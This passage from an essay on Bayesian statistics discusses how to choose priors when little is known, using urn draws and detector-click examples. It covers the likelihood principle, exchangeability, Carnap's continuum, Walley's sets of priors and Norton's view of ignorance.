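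The priors' estimates do not converge either unless white balls accumulate. After three white balls in a great many draws, the posterior means are close to $4/n_0$, $3.5/n_0$ and $3/n_0$. The uniform prior's estimate is a third larger than Haldane's whether $n_0$ is a thousand or a million. If one ball in a million is white, seeing ten white balls takes about ten million draws. If the urn contains only red balls, no white balls will appear however many draws are made.

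### Waiting for the third event

For events that happen in time, such as clicks of a detector at an unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour, a physicist can avoid counting. They start a clock and stop it at the third click. The time $t$ is a continuous datum with density

$$f(t\mid\lambda)=\tfrac12\,\lambda^3t^2e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The average time between clicks, $\tau=1/\lambda$, is a scale parameter with factor $1/\tau$, as in the lifetime problem. In terms of the rate, the factor is $1/\lambda$.

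A colleague instead counts clicks for exactly ten hours and gets three. The probability of this is $(10\lambda)^3e^{-10\lambda}/6$. No continuous group relabels the count, so the theory gives no unique factor for this experiment. Suppose that the first physicist's third click also came after ten hours. The two likelihoods are $50\,\lambda^3e^{-10\lambda}$ and $167\,\lambda^3e^{-10\lambda}$, which differ only by a constant. But the posterior depends on the factor or prior that goes with them:

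| Factor or prior | Mean rate per hour | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\lambda$ | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Jeffreys's prior for counts, $1/\sqrt\lambda$ | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Uniform | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Under Podobnik and Živko's theory, the physicist who waited should be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.63. The colleague has seen the same number of clicks in the same number of hours, but has no justified probability to report.

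Jeffreys's rule also gives $1/\lambda$ for the waiting time. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, explain that a stopping rule multiplies the Fisher information of a single observation by the expected number of observations. With one parameter, this multiplies Jeffreys's prior by the square root of that number. For clicks, the expected duration replaces the expected number of observations. Waiting for three clicks takes $3/\lambda$ hours on average, so the prior changes from $1/\sqrt\lambda$ to $1/\lambda$.

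Recording times is not enough by itself. Suppose the colleague had noted the time of every click but still stopped after ten hours. Given the number of clicks, each is equally likely to have come at any time in the ten hours, whatever the rate is, so the times add no information about $\lambda$. The fixed duration also prevents the comparison of clocks from working as before. The symmetry returns only if the clicks determine when the experiment ends.

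Recording waiting times instead of counts does not always help. With an urn, the number of draws until the third white ball is still a whole number, so invariance still does not fix the prior. If a detector never clicks, the physicist has no waiting time to analyze, and if they give up after ten hours, they have a count of zero.

### The likelihood principle

Giving the two physicists different answers violates the likelihood principle, under which two results with proportional likelihoods for the same parameter support the same conclusions about it, even if they come from different experiments. In *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, Zech (2002) discusses a similar pair of rate measurements with four events and writes that followers of the principle would make the same bets on the rate in both cases.

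He suggests testing this by simulating both designs many times at each of two rates, say 0.2 and 0.6 per hour. Counts of three in ten hours and waits of very nearly ten hours for the third click both occur about half as often at the higher rate. The data therefore favour the lower rate equally strongly under either design.

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two others, which can be illustrated with the two stopping rules for the urn. The probability of drawing one white ball in ten planned draws is $10\,\theta(1-\theta)^9$, and the probability that the first white ball appears on the tenth draw is $\theta(1-\theta)^9$. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which experiment to carry out. If one of these two results occurs, the probability that it came from the ten planned draws is 10/11, whatever $\theta$ is. Learning which of the two occurred therefore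 adds no information about $\theta$, so by the *sufficiency principle* they are equivalent evidence in the combined experiment. By the *conditionality principle*, a result of the combined experiment is equivalent to the same result of the experiment that the coin selected. The two results are therefore also equivalent without the coin toss.

Mayo, in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), rejects the derivation. She takes conditionality as an instruction to use the sampling distribution of the experiment actually performed, which conflicts with treating the two results alike in the first step. Dawid, in his 2014 discussion of her paper, replies that Birnbaum's principle instead requires two inferences to be identical, and that the proof is valid under that meaning.

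Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues that sufficiency is irrelevant to the theorem, which depends on a known flaw in conditionality and is therefore almost vacuous. *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) makes part of this argument precise for finite experiments, with proofs verified in the proof-checking language Lean. It shows that a chain of four conditioning steps connects any two results with proportional likelihoods. If every step leaves the conclusions unchanged, the likelihood principle follows from conditionality alone. The remaining dispute is whether conditioning does leave conclusions unchanged, because some statisticians hold that it improves an inference, and then the steps cannot be followed in both directions.

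Bayesians can reach the principle more directly. If a prior describes what a person believes about the rate, it is the same for both designs, and the constant in front of the likelihood cancels in Bayes' theorem. Evans's 2014 discussion of Mayo's paper makes a similar point, that for people with proper priors a form of the principle follows from conditional probability. The statistician Leonard Savage at first thought it scandalous to ignore the stopping rule, but by 1962 he could scarcely believe that anyone would "resist an idea so patently right", a remark quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018).

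Podobnik and Živko can depart from the principle because their factor depends on the specified sampling model and does not describe beliefs about the rate. The two physicists have different models, so desideratum IIIc does not require them to agree. After the first datum, both use Bayes' theorem, and the design of later experiments no longer matters.

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, defends letting the design matter on more general grounds. He defines a likelihood as a function on a family of distributions, where the parameter is only a label. Two experiments with different families therefore cannot have proportional likelihoods, just as fifty Canadian dollars and fifty US dollars are not the same amount. He also notes that Fisher information can differ between experiments that share a parameter. For the clicks, it is $10/\lambda$ for the count and $3/\lambda^2$ for the wait.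 These are equal at a rate of 0.3, but at 0.6 the count provides twice as much information.

This explains why the two designs have different error rates. It is less convincing as a reason for different beliefs about $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ is a property of the radioactive source and has the same meaning and unit in both experiments. The analogy with dollars would fit better if the physicists were measuring two different sources.

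Error rates give a better reason to consider the design. An upper limit of 0.63 is exact for the physicist who waited, but the usual frequentist limit for the colleague who counted is 0.78. A rule that must be safe under both designs would need the larger limit. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) argues that using the larger limit makes sense when nobody knows the stopping rule, but is unnecessary when the rule is known. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) raises the opposing worry that priors computed from the sampling rule make conclusions depend on intentions. If a notebook records three clicks in ten hours but not why the physicist stopped, a user of such priors does not know which one to apply.

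Podobnik and Živko face a further difficulty because their own desideratum IIIa can connect the two designs. Suppose a physicist waits ten hours for the third click, then counts three more clicks in the next ten hours. If the physicist analyzes the waiting time first, using its factor $1/\lambda$, the mean rate is 0.30 per hour. Analyzing the count first gives 0.35 with a uniform prior and 0.325 with Jeffreys's prior for counts. The two orders agree only if the count also has the factor $1/\lambda$. Applied to both experiments together, IIIa would therefore fix a factor for a count, which symmetry alone could not do.

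To avoid this, Podobnik and Živko would have to restrict IIIa to data from a single family, as with the two voltage meters. If they accepted it instead, they would have a posterior for any positive count of clicks, but still none for a count of zero.

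## What weaker symmetries and sets of priors can offer

Someone who has drawn ten red balls and no white ones is far from the Gaussian limit and has no waiting time to analyse. But discrete data have other symmetries besides the exchange of two colours. For example, we can reorder the draws, or permute the colours when there are more than two. These symmetries narrow the choice of prior but don't determine it, and some writers have concluded that a person in this position should use a set of priors instead of a single one.

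### Indifference to the order of the draws

Suppose a person knows nothing that distinguishes one draw from another. Swapping the labels of the first and third draws then leaves the problem unchanged, so desideratum IIIc requires white-red-red to have the same probability as red-red-white. Such probabilities are called *exchangeable*, which means that the probability of a sequence depends on how many balls of each colour it contains and not on their order.

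The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability implies a prior. If the draws could go on forever, the probability of any particular sequence with $n$ white balls in $n_0$ draws is

$$\int_0^1\theta^{n}(1-\theta)^{n_0-n}\,dF(\theta),$$

where $F$ is some probability distribution for the long-run fraction of white balls. To see why, imagine a million draws of which $M$ are white. All arrangements of the $M$ white balls are equally probable, so the first ten draws are like ten draws without replacement from an urn with a million balls, $M$ of them white. Removing ten balls hardly changes such an urn, so the draws are almost independent, with chance $\theta=M/10^6$. Averaging over the person's probabilities for $M$ gives the formula, which becomes exact as the million grows without limit.

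The sequence has to be unlimited. If someone draws both balls from an urn holding one white and one red, white-red and red-white are equally probable, but two balls of the same colour are impossible. No distribution $F$ gives this result, because $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$ would both have to average zero, which would require $\theta$ to be always 0 and also always 1.

Anyone who assigns exchangeable probabilities to all future draws therefore reasons as if they had a prior. But the theorem allows any prior $F$. Bayes's uniform prior gives exchangeable probabilities, and so does the belief that all sequences are equally probable. Requiring the probabilities to stay the same when the colours are swapped adds only the condition that the prior be symmetric about one half.

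### Johnson's postulate and Carnap's continuum

W. E. Johnson introduced exchangeability in 1924, before de Finetti, and looked for a further assumption that would narrow the choice of prior. Suppose the urn holds $k$ colours and $n_i$ of the $n_0$ draws have given colour $i$. Johnson's *sufficientness postulate* makes the probability that the next ball has colour $i$ depend only on $n_i$ and $n_0$, not on how the other draws divide among the other colours. His proof of what the postulate implies appeared in 1932, after his death, and *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell, 1984) fills several gaps in it.

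For three or more colours, this almost determines the rule. Let $f(n_i)$ be the probability of colour $i$ after $n_0$ draws, with the same function for every colour. Imagine that one earlier ball had been of colour $i$ instead of colour $j$. Only two of the probabilities change, and the total must remain 1, so

$$f(n_i+1)-f(n_i)=f(n_j)-f(n_j-1).$$

Now let $n_j=1$ and give all the remaining draws to a third colour. The count $n_i$ can then be anything from 0 to $n_0-1$, while the right side is always $f(1)-f(0)$. Each additional ball of a colour therefore raises its probability by the same amount, which means that $f(n_i)=a+bn_i$. Since the $k$ probabilities add up to one, $ka+bn_0=1$. With $\lambda=ka/b$ (a constant unrelated to the event rates of earlier sections), the rule becomes

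$$P(\text{next ball has colour }i)=\frac{n_i+\lambda/k}{n_0+\lambda}.$$

Exchangeability requires $\lambda$ to be the same for every draw. Otherwise, drawing colour $i$ and then $j$ would not always be as probable as drawing $j$ and then $i$. The corresponding priors are symmetric Dirichlet distributions, which extend the symmetric beta priors to more than two colours.

With only two colours the postulate is empty, because the number of white balls drawn and the total number of draws fix the number of red ones. Zabell therefore has to assume directly that the probability is linear in the count. This excludes some reasonable beliefs. Suppose a person assigns probability one half to somebody having put in equal numbers of white and red balls, and otherwise takes the white fraction to be uniformly distributed. After three draws with 0, 1, 2 or 3 white balls, this person's probability that the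 next ball is white is 0.30, 0.46, 0.54 or 0.70, which is not linear in the count.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap arrived at the same family of rules without knowing of Johnson's work, and in 1952 called it the continuum of inductive methods. The constant $\lambda$ determines how many draws it takes to outweigh the equal starting shares, and the postulate does not favour any particular value. For two colours, $\lambda=2$ corresponds to the uniform prior and $\lambda=1$ to Jeffreys's. After ten draws, all red, the probability that the next ball is white is 0.083 with $\lambda=2$, 0.045 with $\lambda=1$ and 0.33 with $\lambda=20$.

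The postulate goes beyond IIIc. Suppose ten draws have produced no green ball. If all ten were red, the urn may hold little else, but if they were of ten different colours, an eleventh colour seems much more likely. Johnson's rule gives green the same probability in both cases. The statistician I. J. Good objected that the rule ignores this kind of information, which is important when biologists sample species, and desideratum IIIb forbids ignoring relevant evidence. Johnson did not think the postulate applied everywhere.

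### A set of priors instead of one

Carnap's rule also depends on how a person lists the colours. Suppose someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red marbles from a bag whose contents are unknown. With $\lambda=2$, the probability that the next marble is red is 0.25 if the list is "red" and "not red", but 0.19 if it is "red", "blue", "green" and "other". The statistician Walley (1996), who used this example, required that such inferences not depend on the list, since a person who knows nothing about the bag cannot know which colours to list.

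Together with symmetry between the colours, this requirement rules out any single starting probability. If red must have a probability of at least $p$, then by symmetry so must each of the $k$ colours on the list, so $p$ cannot exceed $1/k$. The list can be as long as we like, so $p$ must be zero. On the list "red" and "not red", symmetry gives "not red" the same lower bound of zero, so the upper bound for red is 1. Before any draw, the person can therefore say only that the probability of red lies between 0 and 1.

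Someone who admitted every possible prior would never get beyond this range, because some priors are too stubborn for any given amount of data to move. Walley therefore used a smaller set. For two colours it contains all the beta priors

$$\pi(\theta)\propto\theta^{st-1}(1-\theta)^{s(1-t)-1},\qquad 0<t<1,$$

with $s$ fixed. Each acts like $s$ imaginary balls, of which a share $t$ are white. Updating every prior by Bayes' theorem gives a probability of $(n+st)/(n_0+s)$ for white next, and letting $t$ vary gives the range

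$$\frac{n}{n_0+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{n+s}{n_0+s}.$$

With $s=2$, this is 0 to 0.167 after ten red balls. For the marbles, the probability of red is between 0.125 and 0.375 on either list, because combining colours adds their imaginary marbles together and leaves $s$ unchanged.

The set of priors also avoids a result that troubled Podobnik and Živko, in which a person who has drawn only red balls from a hundred unrelated urns is nearly certain that there are white balls in some of them. With $s=2$, the probability that at least one urn has an expected white count above 3 ranges from 0 to practically 1, so the person no longer claims that there are white balls but has no useful information about them either.

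The choice of $s$ is largely a matter of judgment. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, recommends 1 or 2, because a value near zero reproduces Haldane's overconfident prior and a very large one prevents learning. The choice can affect decisions. In the earlier example, the new operation has had no deaths and the established one kills 5% of patients. After ten survivors, the range for the new risk includes 5%, so the set of priors does not settle which operation is safer. The upper bound first falls below 5% after 39 survivors if $s=2$, but after 20 if $s=1$.

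Error rates provide some reason to take $s$ to be at least 1. For $s=1$, the most extreme priors in the set are $1/(1-\theta)$ and $1/\theta$, which produce the Clopper–Pearson limits. In Bernard's example of eight successes and two failures, the probability that the chance of success is at most one half ranges from 0.011 to 0.055. The usual frequentist error probabilities for this hypothesis all lie in the same range, whether the experimenter fixed the number of trials, successes or failures. A user of the set can therefore ignore the stopping rule, as the likelihood principle requires, and still respect the error rates. This compromise is attractive, but it comes from a concern with frequencies, not from Jaynes's desiderata.

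It is also unclear whether Walley's invariance requirement leads only to sets of this form. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007) found in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* that these sets are the only ones within a certain class that also meet a condition on how predictions behave under conditioning. Whether they are unique more generally remained open.

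### When a set of priors cannot learn

Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) found in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that nothing can be learned with Walley's sets of priors if observations can be wrong. Suppose an observer reads two balls as white. If the observer never misreads a colour, the set with $s=2$ puts the probability that the next ball is white between 0.5 and 1. If each colour has any chance of being misread as the other, the probability keeps its starting range of 0 to 1, however many balls the observer reads.

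The most extreme priors cause this. If $t$ is close enough to zero, the prior probability of white balls is so low that two misreadings are more probable than two white balls. Enough data would eventually outweigh any single prior in the set, but for any amount of data the set contains a prior that has not yet been outweighed. In an example with 35 readings and a 20% error rate, almost every prior gives one of the categories a probability of about 0.34. The probability climbs toward 1 only for $t$ above 0.99999.

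Excluding such priors would restore learning, but the starting range would no longer be 0 to 1. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) showed that the problem affects other sets of priors with a starting range of 0 to 1, and that it arises in ordinary cases such as an imperfect medical test.

The example of the ball in a dim room helped to justify Bayes' theorem for a single draw, but here it counts against the set of priors. With $s=2$, after one white ball is seen with certainty, the probability that the next ball is white lies between 1/3 and 1. If the dim light leaves even the slightest doubt about the first ball's colour, the range widens to 0 to 1. Podobnik and Živko's version of desideratum II forbids such a jump after a tiny change in knowledge.

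### Norton's case against probabilities for ignorance

*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) concludes from invariance that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. Norton relies on relabellings that restore the original labels when applied twice, such as exchanging white and red, because each description then relates to the other in the same way. Two clocks don't meet this standard, since anyone who knows that one runs sixty times as fast as the other can tell them apart. A defender of Jaynes could reply that neither physicist needs to know about the other's clock.

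Suppose that all we know about a number $x$ is that it lies between 0 and 1. The relabellings

$$x'=1-x\qquad\text{and}\qquad x'=1-\sqrt{2x-x^2}$$

both undo themselves and preserve the range, so $x'$ should have the same distribution as $x$ in either case. Under $1-x$, the numbers below 0.2 become those above 0.8, so these two ranges must be equally probable. Under the square-root formula, the numbers below 0.2 become those above 0.4. The numbers above 0.8 must then be as probable as those above 0.4, which leaves no probability for the range between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument with other numbers in place of 0.2 removes the probability from every part of the range.

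Jaynes had recognized in 1973 that a problem can leave so much unspecified that no distribution has all the required symmetries. Norton notes that the corresponding chapter of Jaynes's textbook omits this admission. For example, if we know only a number's range, there are too many symmetries for any prior to satisfy. This contradiction does not arise for the urn, because the person also knows the binomial formula, which keeps its form only when the colours are swapped. That symmetry alone is not enough to determine a prior.

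For complete ignorance, Norton proposes a single degree of belief, $I$, for every statement that is neither certain nor impossible. If we know nothing about A, exchanging it with "not A" should make no difference, so both have the same degree. If A implies B, we cannot believe A more than B, or "not B" more than "not A". Since each statement has the same degree as its negation, A and B must also have equal degrees. $I$ cannot be a probability, because it would have to be one half, and three mutually exclusive alternatives cannot each have probability one half.

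Norton also rejects sets of probabilities as a way to represent ignorance. If each statement is given the probability of its negation, the results no longer form a probability distribution. For a fair die, "one" and "two" would each get 5/6, but "one or two" would get only 4/6. The set of all probability distributions therefore changes under this swap. Walley could reply that the bounds stay the same, since a statement with the range 0 to 1 has a negation with the same range.

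More seriously, Norton's state of ignorance is hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating, as he acknowledges. It may describe a person who has not yet drawn a ball, but it does not explain how ten draws should change that person's beliefs. In *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of a later book, Norton denies that there are universal rules for inductive inference. If he is right, defenders of Cox's theorem can no longer answer Halpern's counterexample in their usual way, by insisting on one rule for every problem.

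### Staying qualitative

Podobnik and Živko would express plausibility in numbers where a continuous symmetry supports them. For small counts, they would use the qualitative reasoning that Pólya had favoured in all cases.

De Finetti's theorem indicates how far qualitative reasoning can go. Let $m$ be the average of $\theta$ under any prior, which is also the probability that the next ball is white. After a red ball this becomes

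$$\frac{m-E[\theta^2]}{1-m}\le m,$$

because $E[\theta^2]$ is at least $m^2$. A red ball therefore never makes white more probable, whatever the prior, and it makes white less probable unless the person was already certain of $\theta$. So everyone who regards the draws as exchangeable can agree that twenty red balls are at least as strong a reason as ten to expect another red one.

Other comparisons do depend on the prior. Suppose one urn has given 1 white ball in 10 draws and another has given 2 in 15. With a uniform prior, the next ball is more likely to be white from the urn with 15 draws (0.176 against 0.167). With a prior equivalent to having already drawn ten balls of each colour, white is more likely from the urn with 10 draws (0.367 against 0.343). Podobnik and Živko describe degrees of belief from small counts as "still comparable" even though they have no numerical values, which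 is true of ten red balls against twenty but not of these two urns.

### Giving up real-valued plausibilities

The table compares what the different positions allow a person to say about the next ball after ten red ones, and what they cost.

| Position | Probability of white next | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable draws and colours | Anything from 0 to 0.5 | People with the same knowledge may disagree, contrary to IIIc |
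| Carnap's rule, $\lambda=2$ | 0.083 | Assumes linearity and a value of $\lambda$ |
| Walley, $s=2$ | 0 to 0.167 | Gives up single real numbers (I) and assumes a value of $s$ |
| Norton | No number | Gives up real numbers (I) and has no rule for learning from draws |
| Podobnik and Živko | Lower than before the draws | Suspends real numbers (I) for small counts |

Giving up desideratum I is a serious loss, because Cox's proof begins by treating plausibilities as real numbers. Walley's approach loses the least, because each prior in the set still obeys the product and sum rules. The order of the draws therefore does not matter, and IIIa holds. But Cox's theorem no longer explains why a person should update a whole set this way. Bernard appeals instead to coherence, which requires all of a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. This is a stronger requirement than avoiding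 bets that add up to a sure loss.

Sets of priors do not fully satisfy IIIc either, since two people with the same knowledge can choose different values of $s$, just as followers of Carnap can choose different values of $\lambda$. A surgeon whose first ten patients survived also still has to choose an operation for the eleventh. Knowing that the risk is between 0 and 0.167, and lower than it seemed before, is compatible with either choice, so the surgeon needs another reason to decide.
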